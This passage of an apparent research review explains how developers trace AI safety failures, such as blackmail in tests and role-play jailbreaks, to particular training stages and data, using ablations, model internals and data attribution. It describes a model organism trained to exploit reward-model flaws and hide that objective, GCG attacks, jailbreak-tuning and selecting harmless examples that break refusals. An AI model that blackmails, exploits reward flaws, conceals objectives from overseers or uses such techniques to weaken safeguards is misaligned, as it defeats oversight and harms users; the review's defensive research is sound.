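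Fine-tuning on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well in very similar situations lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Using transcripts in which the model also reasoned about its ethical obligations lowered the rate to about 3%.

Finally, Kutasov and colleagues followed four versions of a small model through reinforcement learning. The earlier improvements lasted, and even the version without special preparation got better. They took this as evidence against the other two explanations.

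The conclusion is reasonable, but this last experiment provides little evidence about whether training on coding or other abilities had caused the problem, because its reinforcement learning used only tasks aimed at making the model harmless. A direct test would compare training with and without tasks for those abilities. More generally, a treatment can work without showing what caused the failure. For example, stories about well-behaved AIs might reduce blackmail wherever the tendency came from.

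Other experiments in the same work isolate causes more cleanly. Kutasov and colleagues used a multi-step process to build a small dataset in which the model advises users about ethical dilemmas. Training on the full dataset reduced the misbehaviour rate to about 1%. When they left out the step that rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate was 19%. Leaving out a step that improved the users' questions gave 2%, a difference within the margin of error, so most of the reduction came from rewriting the answers.

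Researchers took reinforcement learning tasks that contained harmful requests or jailbreak attempts, kept the users' messages the same, and added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model didn't need. Including these tasks in training made the model improve faster on blackmail tests and similar ones. Because the users' messages hadn't changed, the difference came from the system prompts and tool descriptions. A developer could use the same design to find out why refusals fail inside long fictional set-ups. They would place identical requests in more varied stories during training, then measure how often role-play jailbreaks work.

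According to Kutasov and colleagues, when Anthropic researchers suspect that a reinforcement learning task has caused a problem, their standard process is now to train with and without that task.

### Tracing a cause that researchers planted

It's hard to test a tracing method on an ordinary model because nobody knows the cause of the failure in advance, so researchers can plant a cause themselves and check whether the method finds it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B the hidden objective of exploiting supposed flaws in the reward models that score answers during training.

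The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing about 50 such flaws, for example a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then used preference training to teach it to exploit the flaws when answering, and a final round of preference training to teach it to hide the objective when questioned. After each stage, they gave the model 100 prompts for each of ten flaws, five of which they had left out of the preference training. They also ran 100 automated interrogations.

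| After training on | How often it exploited the flaws | How often it revealed the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | Less often than later | Often |
| Answers that exploit the flaws | More often, including flaws left out of this training | Often |
| Hiding the objective | About as often as before | Almost never |

Running both tests at every stage correctly traced the two behaviours to different parts of training. A tester who used only interrogations would have thought that the final stage removed the objective, even though the model still acted on it just as often.

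Sheshadri and colleagues also replaced preference training with supervised fine-tuning on the highest-scoring answers. The resulting model was worse at extending its behaviour to flaws it hadn't practised exploiting. How far a behaviour spreads can therefore depend on the training method as well as the content of the data.

### Comparing the inside of the model before and after

Behaviour alone may not reveal what training changed, so researchers can also compare a model's internal activations. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, each of which tends to respond to particular content. One feature was active both when the model exploited many of the flaws and when it processed the invented documents from the first stage of training. This suggests that the model had linked its behaviour to the content of those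 documents.

The evidence has limits. The researchers found the feature among the 20 most active ones, and in the original Llama model it responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including some about machine learning. They don't report switching the feature off to see whether the model stopped exploiting the flaws, so it could be a sign of the behaviour without helping to produce it.

Comparing a model's internals before and after a training stage can also reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compared OLMo 2's activations before and after preference training and found several new behaviours. One of them came from contaminated preference data, and ordinary safety tests missed it because a harmless-looking formatting instruction triggered it.

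For the role-play jailbreak, the company could compare its checkpoints at steps 2,000 and 3,000. If the refusal direction is the same in both, it could measure how far the role-play prompts' activations lie along that direction at each step. If the activations moved away from refusal, the company could run the later model with them moved back to their earlier position. If the model then refused again, the shift would help explain how the jailbreak came to work. The company would still need a training experiment to find out which data or reward produced the shift.

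### When the cause comes before the failure

A failure can appear at one training stage even though a different stage explains why one model fails more than another. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained six copies of one partly pretrained OLMo 2 1B model on a final 500 million tokens, about 1% as much text as the model had already been trained on. Each copy received a different kind of text: ordinary web pages, filtered web pages, writing about norms, mathematics, synthetic educational material, or safety text containing harmful scenarios with critiques of unsafe answers.

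All six copies then had the same supervised fine-tuning, which included refusal examples. Afterwards they performed almost identically. The web and safety copies differed by about one point on refusal, general ability and following instructions, and the safety copy did not score higher on any of them.

The same preference training, which aimed at helpfulness, then weakened refusal in both copies by different amounts. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and by 24.0 in the safety copy. Lu and colleagues call the difference "protection":

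protection = fall in the web copy − fall in the safety copy = 8.2 points.

As in the two-by-two example, this is an interaction, here between the pretraining text and the preference training. Preference training weakened refusals in both copies, but the pretraining text affected how much. A developer who tested only checkpoints would correctly find that refusals weakened during preference training. If they then repeated only that stage, they could not discover why two of their models had weakened by different amounts.

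Lu and colleagues found the same pattern when they used reinforcement learning to teach the two copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both learned equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 in the safety copy. Nothing in the arithmetic reward concerned safety, so a developer might never suspect that this training had weakened refusals.

They also tested the order of the text by training two more copies on the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders. Refusal later fell by an average of 21 points over three tests when the safety text came last, and by 36 when it came first. A developer who compared only lists of datasets would miss this cause, because the two lists would be identical.

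The effect was much smaller under conditions closer to those of a finished commercial model. When Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens to a model that had already seen about 4 trillion, the protection fell from about nine points to half a point. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. The study measured refusals of harmful requests but didn't test jailbreaks, so we can't assume the safety copy would also resist role-play better.

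*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) ran the GCG jailbreak attack on models that began safety-related pretraining at different points. Starting it 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining made the models significantly more robust, but only when they generated answers with a method called SafeBeam. With ordinary generation, the timing made no noticeable difference. A developer that traces a jailbreak to pretraining should therefore rerun the test with the generation method its product uses.

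## How is a shared weakness traced to particular training data?

Training experiments can narrow a jailbreak's cause to one dataset, but that dataset may contain hundreds of thousands of examples. A developer that finds the examples responsible can remove them from every version's training data. Searching for harmful text often isn't enough to find them, because examples that look harmless can also weaken a model's refusals.

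### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning safety-trained models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, made them more likely to answer harmful requests. People can also weaken a model's safety training deliberately through jailbreak-tuning, which means fine-tuning the model on data designed to make it comply with jailbreaks.

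The accidental damage from fine-tuning is often small. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on six datasets, then attacked each model with GCG and two other automated methods. The table shows the average success rate over the three attacks.

| Fine-tuning data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.8% |
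| Electrical engineering | 20.0% |
| Alpaca | 20.4% |
| Legal questions | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% |
| Harmful answers, first collection | 42.5% |
| Harmful answers, second collection | 61.7% |

The published percentages are consistent with testing 80 requests per attack. If so, only about seven more attempts out of 240 succeeded on the legal and cybersecurity models than on the original, and repeating the fine-tuning with another random seed might change the rate by as much. Scores on general knowledge and maths barely changed even after the harmful fine-tuning, so a company that checked only those scores would have missed even the large increases in successful attacks.

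Pandey and colleagues also looked for dataset features that correlate with higher attack success. Toxic wording and longer answers both had correlations of about 0.7, with *p*-values near 0.001. Those *p*-values would be right for 18 independent observations, but the study has only six datasets, each apparently counted once per attack. With six observations, a correlation of 0.71 has a *p*-value above 0.1. The two harmful datasets also have the longest answers on average, so these results can't separate the effect of length from that of harmful content.

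### When a few examples do most of the damage

A dataset with a small average effect can still contain examples that do much more damage on their own. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which He and colleagues used gradients to find such examples. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change each of the model's weights. He and colleagues selected 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers. Fine-tuning on these raised the attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Many of the selected examples were lists or maths questions.

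In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) got a similar result without comparing examples to harmful answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the 100 examples that scored highest on a gradient measure of how unusual each one is. GPT-4 rated the model's answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The original model averaged 1.18, and a model fine-tuned on openly harmful examples averaged 3.55.

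| Fine-tuning data | Taken from Alpaca | Taken from Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| The full dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 examples with high scores | 3.47 | 3.71 |

The full datasets contain the same high-scoring examples but did far less damage, so the other examples must have diluted their effect. Even if training on a group of examples alone breaks a model's safety, that doesn't show how much the group contributed when the model trained on the full dataset.

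The same examples, chosen with Llama 2 7B Chat, also weakened Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, as well as models from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. Reused data can therefore give unrelated models a similar weakness. Later versions of a model can also keep the weakness. Most of it remained after Guan and colleagues fine-tuned the damaged model on 2,000 more ordinary examples, although it faded faster when the new examples came from a different dataset. Adding as few as five safety examples to the original fine-tuning data reduced the harm.

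### Why harmless examples might matter

Guan and colleagues found that an early form of their score mostly selected examples with very short answers. Fine-tuning on other very short answers also made the model more harmful. They link this to shallow refusal, because a very short answer consists almost entirely of its opening. When they corrected the score for length, it still selected damaging examples, so length isn't the whole explanation.

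*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, an anonymous conference submission, suggests instead that the model fits a narrow kind of example too closely and loses some of its safety training. The researchers sorted the Alpaca dataset into 20 groups according to Llama 2 7B Chat's representations, then fine-tuned the model on 100 random examples from a group of list questions. Its harmfulness score rose from 0% to 56.33%. Fine-tuning on the 100 examples that most resembled harmful answers produced a score of 40.67%.

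This seems to conflict with the idea that unusual examples cause the harm, since the examples in a group resemble one another. Both could be true if the examples are similar to each other but unusual compared with the model's earlier training. Neither experiment shows that the property used to select the examples makes them harmful. Lists, for instance, may begin in similar ways, which could weaken refusals regardless of their gradients.

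The same submission also tested whether the original safety data affect the outcome. The researchers trained the Llama 2 7B base model on 52,000 conversations and either 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. The safety examples closely resembled the data for a later fine-tuning task in some models but not in others. After that fine-tuning, attack success was up to 10.33% higher in the models trained on the similar safety examples. The same fine-tuning data may therefore do more damage to one source model than another, so a developer may need to examine the earlier safety data as well.

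### Estimating the influence of one example

Training data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a behaviour. The developer first needs to express the behaviour as a number. For the role-play jailbreak, the developer could write a fixed set of role-play prompts with complying answers, and let *m* be the average log-probability the model assigns to those answers. A higher *m* means the model is more likely to comply.

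The choice of *m* matters because some measures could miss the weakness. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces refusals to pairs of training examples, warns that a model may refuse every harmful prompt in a test and still comply with reworded ones. *DataShield* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmless data can still recognise harmful prompts but comply more often. If *m* measured whether the model recognised harm, it could miss this increase in compliance.

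The influence of a training example *z* on *m* is approximately

influence of z = −∇mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

- ∇m lists how quickly *m* rises as each weight increases. The raised T means that it is laid out as a row, so that it can be multiplied by the terms after it.
- L(z) is the loss on example *z*, which is higher when the model predicts the example badly. ∇L(z) is its gradient, which lists how quickly the loss rises as each weight increases.
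- *H*, called the Hessian, is a table of numbers describing how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves around the final weights. H⁻¹ is its inverse. Where the loss is nearly flat, one example can move the weights a long way, and where it is steep, the other examples keep them close to where they are.
- The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

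Suppose a model has only one weight, with ∇m = 2, H = 4 and ∇L(z) = −1. The influence is

−2 × (1/4) × (−1) = +0.5.

The result is positive, so giving *z* more importance in training would raise *m* and make the model more likely to comply. If *z* is one of 1,000 examples, removing it lowers *m* by about 0.5/1,000, or 0.0005. Because *m* is a logarithm, this reduces the probability of complying by only about 0.05% of its current value. Removing 200 examples with the same influence would lower *m* by about 0.1 and the probability by roughly 10%. The effect of a single example would be too small to detect, so developers usually need to test groups.

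The formula is less reliable for large groups because it assumes that the weights change only slightly. It also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but language-model training often stops before then. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

### Cheaper ways to search the data

The simplest approximation, called gradient similarity, leaves out *H* and compares only gradients. In the example above, it gives a score of 2 instead of 0.5. Leaving out *H* can change the order of the examples, but only if the model has more than one weight.

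Suppose ∇m is (1, 1), and the loss has a curvature of 1 for the first weight and 100 for the second. Example A has a loss gradient of (−1, 0) and example B has (0, −3). Gradient similarity gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 3, so B looks more important. The full formula gives A an influence of 1 and B only 0.03.

Reddy and colleagues left out the Hessian because they only needed to rank examples, but leaving it out can change the ranking. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, reports that on models with a billion parameters, methods that approximated curvature found toxic or biased examples better than plain gradient products did. Reddy and colleagues' retraining results, described below, are better evidence that their shortcut is useful.

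A developer can also compare the model's internal representations. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* does this for preference data, in which each prompt has an accepted answer and a rejected one. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the model's average activations on the rejected answer from those on the accepted answer to show which way the pair pushes the model. They calculated a similar difference between harmful and safe answers to 150 test prompts, then ranked the training pairs by how closely their differences matched its direction.

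Training data can be searched for particular words, as OpenAI did when it looked for mentions of goblins. A keyword search takes little compute, but a role-play jailbreak may have no distinctive word to search for. A language model can instead read and rate every example, though it may still miss data that seem harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that toxicity detectors can miss such examples entirely.

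The table compares the four approaches. The dollar figures are the costs given in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* for ranking 378,341 preference pairs.

| Method | Cost | Main ways it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Influence with curvature | Usually the highest, even with approximations | The weights may change too much for the estimate to hold |
| Gradient similarity | $320 | Ignoring curvature can change the ranking, and some versions favour short answers |
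| Representation similarity | $30, after finding the test prompts | It may match the type of question instead of its effect on training |
| Text search | Almost nothing for keywords, $500 for a language-model judge | It can miss damage from harmless-looking text |

The computing resources needed depend heavily on the implementation. Reddy and colleagues calculated gradients for 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors, but their model had only 0.6 billion parameters, and they calculated gradients for only its last four blocks of layers.

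### A high score is only a candidate cause

Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients could be used to trace a failure to training data that looks nothing like it. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers compared the gradients of those harmful answers with those of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 similar but secure ones. In a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%.

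The scores also depended on which model the researchers used to calculate them. Before the insecure-code training, the Mistral figure was only 43.1%, so this method would not have identified the dangerous examples in advance. When they used the fine-tuned Qwen model to analyse Mistral's harmful answers, the figure fell to 24.7%, which means the secure examples usually scored higher. Developers therefore can't assume that scores from one version apply to another, especially if the versions come from different model families.

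Examples that teach the right behaviour can also score highly. Reddy and colleagues scored Tulu 3, a large fine-tuning dataset, by its similarity to unsafe answers and selected the top 20%. These included 39.4% of the examples from WildJailbreak, a part of Tulu 3 that contains refusals of harmful requests. One of the selected examples was a plain refusal. Its gradient may have reflected the subject of the request more than the answer. *DATE-LM* likewise suggests that attribution works best when the data contain no added safety examples.

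Different methods may also identify different training examples as suspect. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that using only one type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A developer can reduce this risk by choosing its methods before seeing any results and reporting what each method found.

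### Retraining without the suspected examples

The developer can test suspected examples by ablation, as with suspected rewards, by training a model without them. The developer should also train a model without a random group of examples of the same size, because removing any data can change the result. Each condition again needs several seeds.

Reddy and colleagues made this comparison with three seeds for each of four models. They removed the top 20% of Tulu 3, about 188,000 examples, and searched for new GCG strings on every resulting model. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

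| Model | Full dataset | Random 20% removed | Top-scoring 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 30.3% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 7.0% |

Removing the high-scoring examples worked better than random removal on every model. It also reduced the success of a multi-turn attack by 2.7 to 6.0 points compared with random removal. The models refused harmless requests about as often as they did when trained on the full dataset, so they weren't simply refusing more. Removing the 20% of examples that a language-model judge rated least safe had much less effect on the three smaller models.

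For the largest model, removing the chosen examples lowered the attack success rate from 11.7% to 7.0%. Removing random examples as a control lowered it to 9.7%, so only 2.7 points of the drop can be attributed to the choice of examples.

Removing more data didn't always lower the jailbreak success rate. On Llama 3.2 1B, the rate fell steadily as the researchers removed up to 20% of the dataset, but returned to 39.0% when they removed 40%. They think the larger cut also removed examples that supported safety.

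This experiment shows that a large group of training examples contributed to the weakness, but not which examples in the group were responsible. The group contained more maths examples with Python error messages, and more simple coding tasks, than expected. Reddy and colleagues describe these patterns as only suggestive. They propose removing just the examples with error messages and retraining, which would directly test whether those examples contribute to the weakness.

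### Mislabelled preferences in OLMo 2

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied the failure that harmless formatting instructions trigger in OLMo 2, continuing through to retraining. In the 7-billion-parameter model, 7.63% of responses were harmful across 120 prompts with 100 responses each. Before preference training, the rate was close to zero.

They ranked the preference pairs in several ways, removed different numbers of them, and repeated the preference training each time. The table shows the resulting harmful response rates.

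| How they chose the pairs | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Gradient similarity | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Representation similarity | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| A language model's toxicity ratings | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |

Representation similarity produced the lowest rate overall, but it did worse than the other two methods when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs. The published error ranges cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. The three random removals differed by 1.5 points, so chance could easily explain the gap between 2.9% and 3.6%, but it is a much weaker explanation for the gap between 2.9% and 6.7%.

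The highest-ranked pairs also showed a plausible reason for the failure. Many contained a harmful request with the labels swapped, so training favoured the answer that complied over the one that refused. The dataset's developers had collected answers from 20 language models, scored them with GPT-4o, and labelled the highest-scoring answer as the accepted one. If they used the same scoring process to build another dataset, it could contain the same mistake even after they removed every bad pair from this one.

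The researchers also tried correcting the labels by swapping the accepted and rejected answers in the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, which lowered the harmful response rate to 1.7%. Swapping the answers in 30,000 random pairs lowered it to 5.0%, so part of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right pairs. Both changes lowered performance on maths problems by about four points.

A further test removed every pair containing an answer from any of four models that appeared unusually often in the suspect data. One version of this test lowered the harmful response rate to 1.17%. However, even counting only their accepted answers, these models contributed to more than 92,000 pairs, about a quarter of the dataset. The right control would be to remove the pairs containing answers from four other models that contributed a similar amount of data.

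The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had the same weakness, with a harmful response rate of about 25%. It can't have inherited the weakness from the 7-billion-parameter model, because the two differ in size. Similar mistakes in the two models' preference data are an obvious possible cause, but the researchers retrained only the smaller model.

The researchers also found a role-play weakness in OLMo 3 7B. On a selected group of prompts, the rate of harmful responses rose from 39.3% before preference training to 70.0% afterwards. The model was already vulnerable before that stage, so preference data can't be the only cause. They didn't repeat the training without the suspected preference pairs, so those pairs are still only a possible cause of the increase.

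### Testing every affected version

The largest model in these retraining experiments has 8 billion parameters. Retraining a leading commercial model several times would cost far more. A developer could use a smaller model to look for suspect training data, but would still need to check the result on the models it plans to release.

Suppose the company with the role-play jailbreak suspects 2,000 creative-writing dialogues. It used them to fine-tune version A, then fine-tuned version B from A. It pretrained version C separately but used the same dialogues in its fine-tuning. The company repeats the training of all three versions with several seeds and gets these average success rates:

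| Dialogues removed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 33% | 28% |
| 2,000 random dialogues | 29% | 32% | 29% |
| 2,000 suspected dialogues | 12% | 13% | 27% |

The suspected dialogues contributed to the weakness in A, and B got much of its weakness from A. To fix B, the company has to repeat B's fine-tuning starting from the new version of A, because removing data from A's training doesn't change the weights that B has already copied.

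Removing the dialogues hardly changed how often the jailbreak worked on C, even though C was trained on them too. C's weakness may have a different cause, or other examples in its training data may teach the same behaviour. The company could test the second explanation by searching C's remaining data for similar examples and removing both groups. If the jailbreak still worked as often, the company would need to look for the cause elsewhere.
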